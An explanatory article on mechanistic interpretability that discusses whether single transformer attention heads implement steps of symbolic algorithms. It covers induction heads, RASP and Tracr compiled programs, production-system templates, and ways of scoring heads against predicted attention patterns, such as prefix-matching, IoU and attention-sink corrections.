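# Matching Transformer Attention Heads to Symbolic Algorithms: Why Single Heads Often Do Not Fit, and What to Do About It

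## What it means for an attention head to match a symbolic algorithm

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind present-day language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, in the usual design, predicts the next token at each position. Units called attention heads move information between positions. Each head determines which positions to read from and what to copy from them. A model may have from a dozen to many thousands of heads.

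Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained network computes by studying its internal parts. The explanation can be a symbolic algorithm, a procedure over discrete variables written by a person, such as "find the last place where the current word occurred and repeat the word that came after it". A researcher who proposes such an algorithm usually looks for the heads that carry out its steps. Matching a head to the algorithm means claiming that the head performs a particular step.

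### One head in formulas

The model keeps one vector at each position, which at first encodes little more than the token. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between all layers. Most transformers alternate attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention.

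Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three weight matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. With the queries and keys stacked as the rows of $Q$ and $K$, and $d$ for the length of a key, the attention pattern is

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of $QK^\top$ is the dot product of query $i$ with key $j$, a score for that pair of positions. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides the results by their sum, so every row of $A$ sums to 1. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask sets the weight on all later positions to zero.

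Suppose three positions score 5, 0 and 0 after division by $\sqrt{d}$. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007, while a symbolic lookup would give 1, 0 and 0. A softmax over finite scores can get arbitrarily close to those values but never reach them, so even an ideal head matches a discrete step only approximately.

The head then mixes the values by these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$:

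$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

An attention head's behaviour depends on two matrix products. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit, determines the attention scores and so where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head moves from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has only attention layers, its output on the second run is a linear function of the input tokens (setting aside the normalisation step that real models include).

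The separation of the QK and OV circuits also limits what one head can do. A head that raises the chance of "mind" after "keep … in", and of "bay" after "keep … at", must also raise the chance of "bay" after "keep … in". The QK circuit relates "keep" to "in" and the OV circuit relates "keep" to "bay", but nothing in the head relates all three words. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the small models they analyzed.

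A layer runs its heads side by side and adds up what they produce:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j$$

Later layers read only this total, not each head's output separately, and this causes much of the difficulty in matching heads to steps.

### What makes a procedure symbolic

People use "symbolic" loosely. In *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022) reviewed seven properties that the literature associates with the word and found most of them neither necessary nor sufficient. One of the two criteria they kept is abstractness, which means that a symbolic rule refers to no specific input. "Map any input to itself" meets this criterion even in a system whose whole vocabulary is a and b, while "map a to a and b to b" does not because it names its inputs.

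An algorithm in this sense has variables, such as "the current token" or "the position where it last occurred", and steps that compute each variable from earlier ones. Some steps need a value from another position, and in a transformer those steps fall to attention. (RASP, a small programming language with operations modelled on attention, makes the correspondence explicit.)

A model can get the right answers without using the rule we have in mind, which is a reason to look inside it. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues describe how people tend to infer that a model has internalised a rule R because R describes the task and the model succeeds at it. This inference also assumes that the model would fail without R, and they argue that researchers rarely have evidence for that. For instance, a model might treat new words correctly because their vectors resemble those of familiar words, without using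 any general rule.

### Why people expected one head per step

The transformer architecture gives some reason to expect individual heads to match symbolic algorithms. Heads work in parallel, each has its own attention pattern, and a row of that pattern with nearly all its weight on one position looks like a pointer in an ordinary program.

Early results seemed to support this. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a transformer that fills in masked words and reads in both directions. They treated each of its 144 heads as a ready-made classifier. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention from the head and checked whether the two stood in a given grammatical relation. They compared the heads with guesses based on distance alone, such as always choosing the next word.

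| Relation | Best single head (% correct) | Best guess by distance (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The first two rows are striking because BERT was not trained on grammar. The row on noun modifiers doesn't show that a head tracks grammar, because a head that simply attended to the next word would score the same. The last row shows no single head that covers syntax as a whole. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on all the heads' attention patterns together with word vectors, it found the right governing word 77% of the time. Some of that gain came from the training and the word vectors, but the classifier also clearly beat versions that lacked BERT's trained attention.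 They took this to mean that BERT's information about syntax is spread over many heads.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, found much the same in larger models. One head linked verbs and objects with 86.4% accuracy, against 40.5% for distance alone. But the full sentence trees they built from single heads' patterns were hardly better than a tree that chains each word to its neighbour, even though their method started from the correct root. The review *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports a hypothesis that a combination of heads encodes even the verb-object relation, but notes that the supporting work was only qualitative.

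### The induction head

The case that did most to encourage the search came from models that predict the next token. Take a text that contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. A model can predict "Potter" in two steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The position of "Potter" now also carries the information "preceded by Harry".
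2. In a later layer, a second head forms its query at the new "Harry" from the current token, and its keys from the "preceded by" information. The best match is the position of "Potter". The head attends there, and its OV circuit raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

The second head is the induction head. Its rule is abstract in the sense above because it holds for any pair of tokens, and a readable head carries out each of its two steps. Elhage and colleagues worked this out from the weights of a two-layer model. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed that those weights can be simple. In a minimal task with a modified transformer, only three dimensions of the parameter space account for the head's emergence during training.

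Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned the idea into a test that works on any model. They give the model a random sequence of tokens and then repeat it. An induction head must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). They also hypothesized that these heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this drop. For their largest models, they ran no removal experiments and relied mainly on correlations, as they acknowledged.

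*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the example as the prototypical circuit, but the larger hypothesis has held up less well. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output summarizes the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. In all three models it tests, removing function-vector heads harms learning from a few examples more than removing induction heads does.

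Even the original two-layer model was more complicated than it first appeared. After Elhage and colleagues fixed a software bug, their analysis showed that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, rather than only the previous one.

### Terms for what a head might be doing

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the residual stream. "This token is a surname" could be one. Superposition means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, which causes some interference between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in small artificial networks and says it is unclear how much carries over to real ones.

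A polysemantic head does several unrelated jobs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". These heads also help with forming acronyms and plain copying.

A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. The previous-token head and the induction head form one. (The "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" are a narrower use of the word, for paths inside a single head.)

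Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which is less likely to push the network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

### Four claims in one sentence

"This head implements step S" can mean at least four things:

1. *Pattern*: the head attends where step S says it should.
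2. *Content*: the head moves the information that step S needs.
3. *Removal*: without the head, the model no longer performs step S.
4. *Exclusivity*: the head does step S and nothing else.

People slide from one to another easily, and each can hold while another fails.

A head with the correct attention pattern may still move almost no information. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in BERT's middle layers goes to the marker that separates two stretches of text. In the head that links objects to their verbs, most other words attend to this marker. Changing the amount of attention on the marker barely affects the output, so they suggest that heads attend to it when their function doesn't apply. Early studies of attention mostly treated the pattern as the explanation. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe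 how this approach failed, partly because other researchers could drastically alter attention patterns without changing the predictions.

A head with the right pattern and the right content can still fail the removal test. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect. Someone who removes heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

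A large effect from removing a head also doesn't show that the head performs the step alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports experiments on eight small open models, all of which have heads that pass the prefix-matching test with scores of at least 0.87, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. In the smallest model, removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The head clearly contributes to copying, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the copying it does itself.

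Exclusivity is the hardest claim to support, because testing a head on a finite set of texts can't rule out that it does something else on other texts. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that also handled looser, more abstract kinds of pattern completion, and took this as evidence that the heads were important. If the proposed algorithm is "copy the token that followed last time", the same finding means that either the exclusivity claim is false for these heads or the algorithm was described too narrowly.

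The following sections test these four claims in turn. Each claim is about a single head, but implementing the algorithm only requires the right total to reach the next layer. A model may therefore compute a step exactly even if no single head meets all four claims, because several heads can share one step and each can also contribute to other steps.

Researchers dispute how often this happens in real language models. He et al. cite an attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2, an early language model, that failed for more than 90% of them, and take this as one sign that heads are the wrong unit. They also list induction heads among the exceptions that mostly sit in a single head. If so, the field's favourite example is unrepresentative. But heads would also be hard to interpret if the model ran some other algorithm, or nothing that could properly be called an algorithm. *Strategy Coopetition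 Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an ambiguous case. Each head in a model's second layer puts, on average, about 0.8 of its attention on the correct token, and this average never gets closer to 1. The heads' patterns differ on individual sequences, and preliminary evidence suggests that they work jointly.

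## Writing the algorithm so that it predicts attention

The induction rule, "find the last place where the current word occurred and repeat the word that came after it", is too incomplete to test against a head. It doesn't specify where a head should attend when the current word is new, or how the model can tell, at one position, which word came just before it. A researcher who decides these details after seeing the attention patterns can make nearly any pattern fit. If she writes the rule as a program before looking at the patterns, the program predicts a matrix of attention weights for every input, and she can check whether a trained head's weights match it.

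### Select and aggregate

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) for writing programs of this kind. Every value in RASP is a sequence with one entry per position. A program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their indices (0, 1, 2 and so on). Operations that change a sequence entry by entry, such as subtracting 1 from every index, correspond to what an MLP layer does. Moving information between positions takes two other operations, which correspond to attention.

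The first, *select*, takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison. It returns a matrix $S$ in which $S_{ij}$ is 1 if key $j$ passes the comparison with query $i$, and 0 otherwise. The second, *aggregate*, takes this matrix and a sequence of values $v$, and averages the selected values in each row:

$$\text{aggregate}(S, v)_i = \frac{\sum_j S_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_j S_{ij}}$$

If the keys are 0, 1, 2, the queries are 1, 2, 3, and each query selects the keys less than it, then the first query selects one key, the second selects two and the third selects all three. With the values 10, 20, 30, *aggregate* averages the selected values for each query and returns 10, 15, 20. If a query selects no keys, *aggregate* returns a default value.

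Dividing each row of $S$ by its sum gives a predicted attention pattern. *Select* is therefore a hypothesis about a head's QK circuit, and the values passed to *aggregate* are a hypothesis about its OV circuit. RASP also keeps programs within a transformer's limits. Each entry of $S$, like an attention score, depends only on one pair of positions, and the number of loop iterations can't depend on the input.

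### Induction on four tokens

Induction takes four lines. The first argument of *select* supplies the keys and the second supplies the queries.

```
prev     = select(indices, indices - 1, ==)
prev_tok = aggregate(prev, tokens)
match    = select(prev_tok, tokens, ==)
output   = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

For the sequence A B C A, in the first line each position selects the position before it, and the second line copies the token there. This makes `prev_tok` (nothing), A, B, C. In the third line, each position selects the positions whose `prev_tok` equals its own token. The last A therefore selects the position of B, whose `prev_tok` is A. The fourth line copies B, which is the program's output at the last position.

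RASP normally lets a position select later positions. Without a mask, the first A would also select B, B would select C, and C would select the final A. A causal mask removes these three selections and leaves their rows empty. For models that predict the next token, *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a causal version of RASP, in which no position can read a later one, and takes the last entry of the output as the prediction.

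A real head can't have an empty row, because softmax makes every row sum to 1. A common remedy is to put a start marker before the text and let a position attend there when it selects nothing else. With the positions in the order start, A, B, C, A, the two predicted attention patterns are

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

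Each row represents the position that attends, and each column represents a position it could attend to. The first matrix describes the previous-token head and the second the induction head.

Only the last row of the second matrix tests the induction rule. The 1s in the first column reflect a convention that the head attends to the first position when there is no match, and a trained head that attended elsewhere in those cases wouldn't contradict the rule.

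The program and the English rule predict different attention when a token has more than one earlier occurrence. On A B A C A, the four lines above predict that the last A puts a weight of 1/2 on B and 1/2 on C, while the English rule puts all the weight on C because it specifies the *last* place. Weiss and colleagues describe an operation for such cases, `select_best`, which keeps only the highest-scoring of the selected positions. On a random sequence repeated once, most tokens have a single earlier occurrence, so the two versions usually predict the same attention. Testing which version a head follows therefore requires inputs where their predictions differ.

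### Why compiled heads are clean

A RASP program can also become an actual transformer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles RASP programs into weights without any training. It first traces the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then builds an attention or MLP block for each operation, assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on, lays out the residual stream, and fills in the weight matrices.

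Compiled heads are easy to read because the compiler keeps variables and operations separate. It gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others and reserved for that variable throughout the network, and it gives every *select* its own head. In a compiled induction program, one head would use only the indices to decide where to attend, copy the token it found there, and write only to the subspace for `prev_tok`. A second head would compare the tokens with `prev_tok` and write only to the output. RASP lets a programmer join two selections with "and" or "or", but Lindner and colleagues left this out of Tracr, partly because supporting it automatically would break the one-to-one match between selections and heads.

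The compiler also makes attention very sharp. With the default settings, a selected position gets a score of 100, the start marker 50 and every other position 0. If a row selects one position, the start marker receives a weight of about $e^{-50}$, which is effectively zero. If a row selects nothing, the start marker receives nearly all the weight.

Training need not produce any of this, because the loss depends on the model's output, and many arrangements of variables and heads give the same output. Lindner and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they compressed compiled models into fewer dimensions. They froze the original weights, trained only a projection into a smaller residual stream, and penalised differences between the compressed model's layer outputs and the original's. A compressed sorting model still reached almost perfect accuracy, but the cosine similarity between its layer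 outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The original used a separate dimension for each possible value of a token's target position, while the compressed model appeared to store the position as a single number. Someone searching the compressed model for the program's encoding of that variable would have failed, even though the researchers had started from that program and trained the model to match the original's layer outputs.

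Compiled models are still useful for checking methods, since a method that can't recover the program a model was compiled from is unlikely to do better on a trained model. Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar". They also point out that RASP can't express a step that only raises or lowers the probability of some tokens, and much of what researchers have found in language models works that way.

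### A larger program: filling in templates

Induction needs two attention steps. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, wrote a program for a much harder task, which they call templatic text generation. The prompt shows one worked example of a transformation and then a new string to transform in the same way. In their main case, the example turns "B C V D E" into "D E V B C". The new string is "F G V J K L", and the right continuation is "J K L V F G". The template is

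$$x \; V \; y \;\mapsto\; y \; V \; x$$

where $x$ and $y$ are slots that hold strings of any length and V is fixed. The symbols carry no meaning, so a model can't use what it knows about English.

Their program is a production system, an old design from symbolic AI in which each rule (a production) pairs a condition with an action. Every position in the text holds a set of variables: its symbol, the region it belongs to (such as the example's question or answer), its slot, and whether it comes first in that slot. A parsing program of 24 productions fills in these variables for the prompt. A second program of 7 productions then writes the continuation one symbol at a time.

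Suppose the model has just written J. To choose the next symbol, a production looks for a position that meets three conditions: the symbol before it is J, that earlier J is in the new question, and the position isn't the first in its slot. The position holding K meets all three, so the production copies K. This is an induction head with two extra conditions.

The extra conditions matter once the model has written L. In the new question, L is the last symbol, and the marker that opens the answer follows it. Plain induction would therefore predict that marker. The production system instead uses two attention steps:

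1. It finds where the slot it has just finished ends in the example's answer, and reads off what kind of slot comes next. Here that is the fixed slot.
2. It finds the start of the fixed slot in the new question, and copies the symbol there, which is V.

The first step compares abstract labels rather than symbols. Each step predicts where attention should go, and at this point in the text the prediction differs from the simpler algorithm's.

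A pair of compilers turns the productions into a transformer with only attention layers, one head per layer and one layer per production. The condition becomes the query and key, and the action becomes the value. The network encodes each variable's value as a 1 in one place and 0s elsewhere, so the dot product of a query and a key counts the variables on which they agree. Position $N$ attends only to

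$$\alpha(N) = \min\left\{\, n \;:\; \frac{q_N \cdot k_n}{\lVert q_N \rVert^2} = 1 \right\}$$

which is the leftmost position that agrees with the query on every variable the query sets. (A production can also ask for the rightmost.) A position that agrees on two variables out of three gets nothing. If no position agrees on all of them, the production does nothing. An ordinary softmax head would give the near miss some weight and would always attend somewhere.

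A standard language model couldn't run this program exactly as written. One parsing production marks a symbol in the example as fixed because the same symbol appears again later, in the new question, which requires looking ahead. The program also repeats some layers until nothing changes, but a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. Smolensky and colleagues present the work as showing what a transformer-like network can compute, and leave open whether trained models compute it that way.

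Their results on trained models give some reason for doubt. They trained several networks on the task from scratch, including a small attention-only transformer. The compiled network correctly answered all 1,000 prompts they took from each test set.

| Test prompts | Trained attention-only transformer (% correct) | Compiled network (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 99.9 | 100 |
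| Seven symbols in each slot | 71.2 | 100 |
| Seven slots | 33.5 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar symbols | 0.7 | 100 |

The last row is evidence against the trained model running the general program, because that program doesn't refer to particular symbols. Smolensky and colleagues also interpret the result as a lack of abstract knowledge. But the result isn't decisive, because the model had seen the unfamiliar symbols only in trivial one-symbol prompts. It may have learned poor vectors for them, and a correct program can fail on bad inputs. Large pretrained models, tested in autumn 2024 on 100 prompts each, ranged from 75% correct (GPT-4) to 5% (the smallest Llama 3.1).

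### Two hypotheses of very different strength

Smolensky and colleagues intend the compiled network as a source of hypotheses about trained networks. These hypotheses have to be about particular programs, because the production language can express any computable function. Claiming only that a model runs *some* program in the language would not rule out any computable function.

One hypothesis concerns where heads attend. For a given production, some head in the trained model should give its strongest attention to the position that the production would read from. A researcher can check this directly. She runs the program on an input, notes the position, and looks at whether the head's largest weight falls there. She doesn't need to know how the model encodes its variables. If $R$ is any rotation of the residual stream and the head's combined query-key matrix $W$ rotates with it, the scores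 don't change:

$$(Rx_i)^\top (RWR^\top)(Rx_j) = x_i^\top W x_j$$

This hypothesis is still fairly easy to satisfy. It concerns only the largest weight, so a head that puts 0.3 on the right position and spreads 0.7 thinly over the others would pass. It also requires only that *some* head match, and a search through hundreds of heads may find a match by chance. But it fails if the model splits the production across several heads so that none of them puts its largest weight on the right position.

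A second hypothesis is that the queries, keys and values of a trained head should match those of the production, but only after projection to a suitable subspace. Requiring a projection is reasonable because Smolensky and colleagues expect trained models to spread each variable over many neurons, possibly with all the variables overlapping on the same ones, so the compiled vectors are unlikely to appear unchanged.

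The trouble is that "suitable" leaves room to fit almost anything. Put $n$ of the model's vectors into the rows of a matrix $X$ with $d$ columns. If the rows are linearly independent, which is possible whenever $n \le d$, then for *any* matrix of targets $Y$ there is a projection $P$ with

$$XP = Y$$

With 500 vectors from a model with 768 dimensions, a researcher can find a projection that reproduces the program's variables perfectly, but she can fit random labels just as well. She can test the hypothesis only by fitting the projection on one set of inputs, evaluating it on another, and comparing the result with that of the same procedure on shuffled labels. Even then, success shows that the model's vectors contain the information, not that the head uses it.

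The vector hypothesis can therefore remain viable when the attention hypothesis fails. A researcher who starts with the attention hypothesis and switches to the vector hypothesis because no head fits is now making a much weaker claim, and should say so.

### One task, several correct programs

A failed match may only mean that the researcher wrote down the wrong program. For example, Weiss and colleagues give a program that uses counting to decide whether a string of brackets of one type is balanced. Each position attends equally to itself and everything before it to get the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. A second attention step, also spread evenly, checks whether that balance was ever negative. Their program for several types of bracket begins with the same counting, but in a later step each closing bracket attends sharply to its opening partner to check that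 the two are of the same type.

On "(())" the two programs make very different predictions for the final bracket. The second attention step of the counting program gives each of the four positions a weight of 1/4. The matching step of the other program gives the first bracket a weight of 1. Both programs get every string with one type of bracket right, so only the model's internals can tell them apart. With two types they differ in their answers as well. In "([)]" each type balances when counted separately, but the pairs cross, and only the matching program notices. Weiss and colleagues also describe two ways to find the partner. One numbers the brackets at each depth and the other takes the latest opening bracket at the right depth, so even "the matching program" isn't a single prediction. (A theorem on bracket languages, which comes up later in connection with how layers divide their work,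 makes the problem worse.)

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two count duplicates. Sun and Toneva made 100 model variants from each program, and all 600 models reached at least 96% accuracy, so high accuracy on this task is very weak evidence of which program a model runs.

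Trained models do depart from the obvious program. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, giving each model the number of layers and heads that its RASP program required. The best model for each task scored between 96% and 100%. The attention patterns fully matched the program on only one task, which was to count how often each token occurs in a text with a start marker.

The program for reversing a string partly matched the trained model. The program first finds the length of the string by attending evenly to all positions, then has each position attend to its mirror image. The model's second head did the mirroring as the program predicts. Its first head attended more to the last position instead, so the model seems to have found the length in some other way. This mismatch in the first head is not a reason to reject the program's correct account of the second.

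The sorting program needs two layers, but models with one layer still averaged 99.0% accuracy. Their attention was fairly even across the text. Weiss and colleagues think these models simply counted how often each token occurred, which is enough to write out the sorted list when the set of possible tokens is small and fixed.

They then trained models on three of the harder tasks, including sorting, with an extra penalty for attention that differed from the program's. These models scored at least 99%, and their attention patterns came to resemble the program's. The architecture can therefore run the program, but ordinary training on the sorting task produced a different solution.

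A researcher with several candidate programs can write all of them down and look for inputs on which their predicted patterns differ. (Another approach, covered later, extracts a program from the trained model instead of proposing one.)

### What to fix before looking at the model

All of this can go into a short written plan before anyone looks at an attention pattern. The plan should start with the inputs, because poorly chosen inputs can make the test worthless. For example, if a researcher tests induction on a random block of 50 tokens repeated once, the correct position in the second copy is always 49 places back. A head that always attends 49 places back, whatever the tokens are, would score perfectly. Varying the block length prevents this, and sequences such as A B A C A distinguish the two versions of the rule.

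The plan should then list the variables and the step that computes each one. For induction these are the current token, the previous token and the position of the match. The list also limits which layers the heads can be in, since the previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the head that uses its output.

The plan should next give the predicted attention matrix for every input and note which rows count. For the induction head, it should leave out rows where the current token has not appeared before, or score them separately as a claim about where idle heads attend. It should also include the patterns predicted by at least one rival program and by a simple positional rule.

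Last, the researcher writes down how many heads she will search and which result would count as failure. For induction, failure could mean that no head puts its largest weight on the predicted position in more than half of the rows that count, or that some head does but fits the positional rule equally well. In either case, she has learned that no single head carries out this step of this program on these inputs.

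## Scoring single heads against the program

A score summarizes in a single number how well the attention a program predicts matches a head's real attention. A head that doesn't follow the program can still score surprisingly high, so researchers need to know that baseline to interpret the score.

### Attention on the predicted position

When a program picks one position in each row, the simplest score is the average weight the head puts on that position. For induction, people call this the prefix-matching score or the induction score. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) defines a target matrix for this score. Its entry $\bar a_{ds}$, for attention from position $d$ back to an earlier position $s$, is 1 when the token just before $s$ matches the token at $d$. All other entries are 0. The head's own weights are $a_{ds}$.

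The score is the share of the head's total attention that falls on the target:

$$\frac{\sum_{d,s} a_{ds}\,\bar a_{ds}}{\sum_{d,s} a_{ds}}$$

The test prompts contain a start token followed by 100 common words in random order, given twice. No word in the first copy has occurred before, so those rows have no target, but they still add to the denominator. Only 100 of the 201 rows can contribute, so even a perfect head would score just under 0.5. A perfect head can score 1 only if the researcher leaves out the rows without a target.

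Published descriptions of the prefix-matching score also differ on which position is the target. In the sequence A B … A, an induction head at the second A should attend to B. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small fills in a person's name, measures attention to B. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes the score as attention to the first A. An appendix by Olsson and colleagues, read literally, describes it as attention to the token before the first A. These may only be slips of wording, but a reported score should still come with its formula. A duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, would score close to 1 on the second definition and close to 0 on the other two.

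A head's score also depends on the test sequences. Olsson and colleagues averaged over 10 examples, each built from 25 random tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) uses 100 random sequences of 25 to 223 tokens, with no repeats inside a sequence, and leaves out the 4% most common and 4% least common tokens. Varying the length rules out heads that always attend a fixed distance back. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) computes separate scores for random text tokens, random speech tokens and mixtures of the two, because a head may score well on one kind of token but not the other.

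For steps that depend only on position, researchers average the attention at a given offset. The previous-token score, for example, is the average of the entries just below the diagonal of the attention matrix. The episodic-memory study extends this to a range of offsets, measured from each word's first occurrence. For each offset from −5 to +5, it averages the head's pre-softmax scores over the words in the second copy. An induction head peaks at +1 and a duplicate-token head at 0. A head that spreads its attention around the right place has a broad hump, which would look like a weak match from the induction score alone.

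### Comparing whole patterns

Some programs spread attention over many positions, like the program that counts brackets. For these, a researcher needs to compare whole rows. One common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap of the real pattern $A$ and the predicted pattern $\hat A$ by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat A) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

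Suppose a head's actual weights in one row are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the program predicts (1, 0, 0). The smaller values at each position sum to 0.6 and the larger ones to 1.4, so the IoU is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. The score is low even though the head's largest weight is on the position the program predicts.

Since both rows sum to 1, the minima and maxima together sum to 2. If $m$ is the overlap, the IoU of a row is therefore

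$$\text{IoU} = \frac{m}{2 - m}$$

An IoU of 0.6 means the two patterns share 75% of their weight, and an IoU of 0.8 means they share 89%. When the program predicts a single position, $m$ is the weight on that position, so IoU ranks such rows in the same order as the simpler score but gives lower numbers.

An idle head might attend mostly to the first token, with weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Its IoU with a program that attends only to the first token is 0.9/1.1 = 0.82. That is almost twice the IoU of the head in the first example, which may be carrying out a real step imperfectly.

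Short texts also raise the score. A model that predicts the next token can attend to only one position in the first row, two in the second and three in the third, so even a poor program gets some of these rows partly right. A program that spreads attention evenly has an IoU of 0.35 with a perfect previous-token head on a text of 4 tokens, and 0.05 on a text of 50.

### Heads that rest on the first token

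An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives a large share of attention although it has little to do with the text. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) cites a finding by Gu et al. that more than 70% of heads show sink behaviour for the first token.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) explains this habit, called an attention sink, as a way to avoid over-mixing. Attention blends information from several positions, and a head can limit the blending by putting its weight on a token that contributes little. If a model was always trained with a start marker, removing the marker at test time removes the sink and greatly reduces performance. A model trained without a marker forms a slightly weaker sink on whatever token comes first. Researchers scoring heads should therefore start their texts the way the training texts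 started. Otherwise, they will measure patterns that the model doesn't normally produce.

A head's sink score is the average weight that the first token receives from all positions. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), removing heads with high sink scores had very little effect on the models. This suggests discarding such heads before the search, but two other papers give reasons not to do so automatically. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studied models that take in sound and images as well as text, reports that removing heads with similar sink scores improved performance in some cases and clearly harmed it in others. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that the average weight on the first token was not enough to identify inactive heads outside the Llama and GPT-2 families.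 The size of the first token's value vector also matters, because a head that puts all its weight on that token adds nothing to the residual stream if the vector is zero, but adds something at every position if it is large.

One remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector, as *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) does with value-weighted attention. For example, if a head puts 0.9 on the start marker, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 on the predicted token, whose value vector has length 2, the products are 0.09 and 0.2. The predicted token then accounts for 69% of the weighted attention, even though the head looks idle in the raw pattern.

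Sinks also appear in searches that measure effects on the output. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a search that inserts a head's attention pattern from later in training into an earlier version of the model and measures the change in the correct token's probability. Many of the top-ranked heads were sinks. Removing heads whose largest weight was always on the first token missed heads that were still becoming sinks, so the search instead excluded heads whose weight on the first token had increased for every attending token.

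### Programs written by a language model

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used IoU to score every head in four models. They recorded each head's attention on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and kept the strongest 2.5% of the weights. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, examples of which tokens attended to which, and asked for a Python function that predicts the head's whole attention matrix from the text. The functions could call standard tools for analysing grammar. The language model revised the leading candidate after one round of feedback on its best and worst predictions. This produced 1,664 programs, one per head, for about $150.

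Here the program comes after the pattern, which reverses the order recommended above. The experiment therefore tests how many heads a short program can describe, not whether a model solves a particular task by a particular algorithm.

For each head, Hayes and colleagues reported the IoU of the program written for that head and the IoU of the best program among all those written for the same model.

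| Model | Heads | Head's own program (mean IoU) | Best program (mean IoU) | Heads better fitted by another head's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 99.9% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | not tested | 0.79 | not tested |

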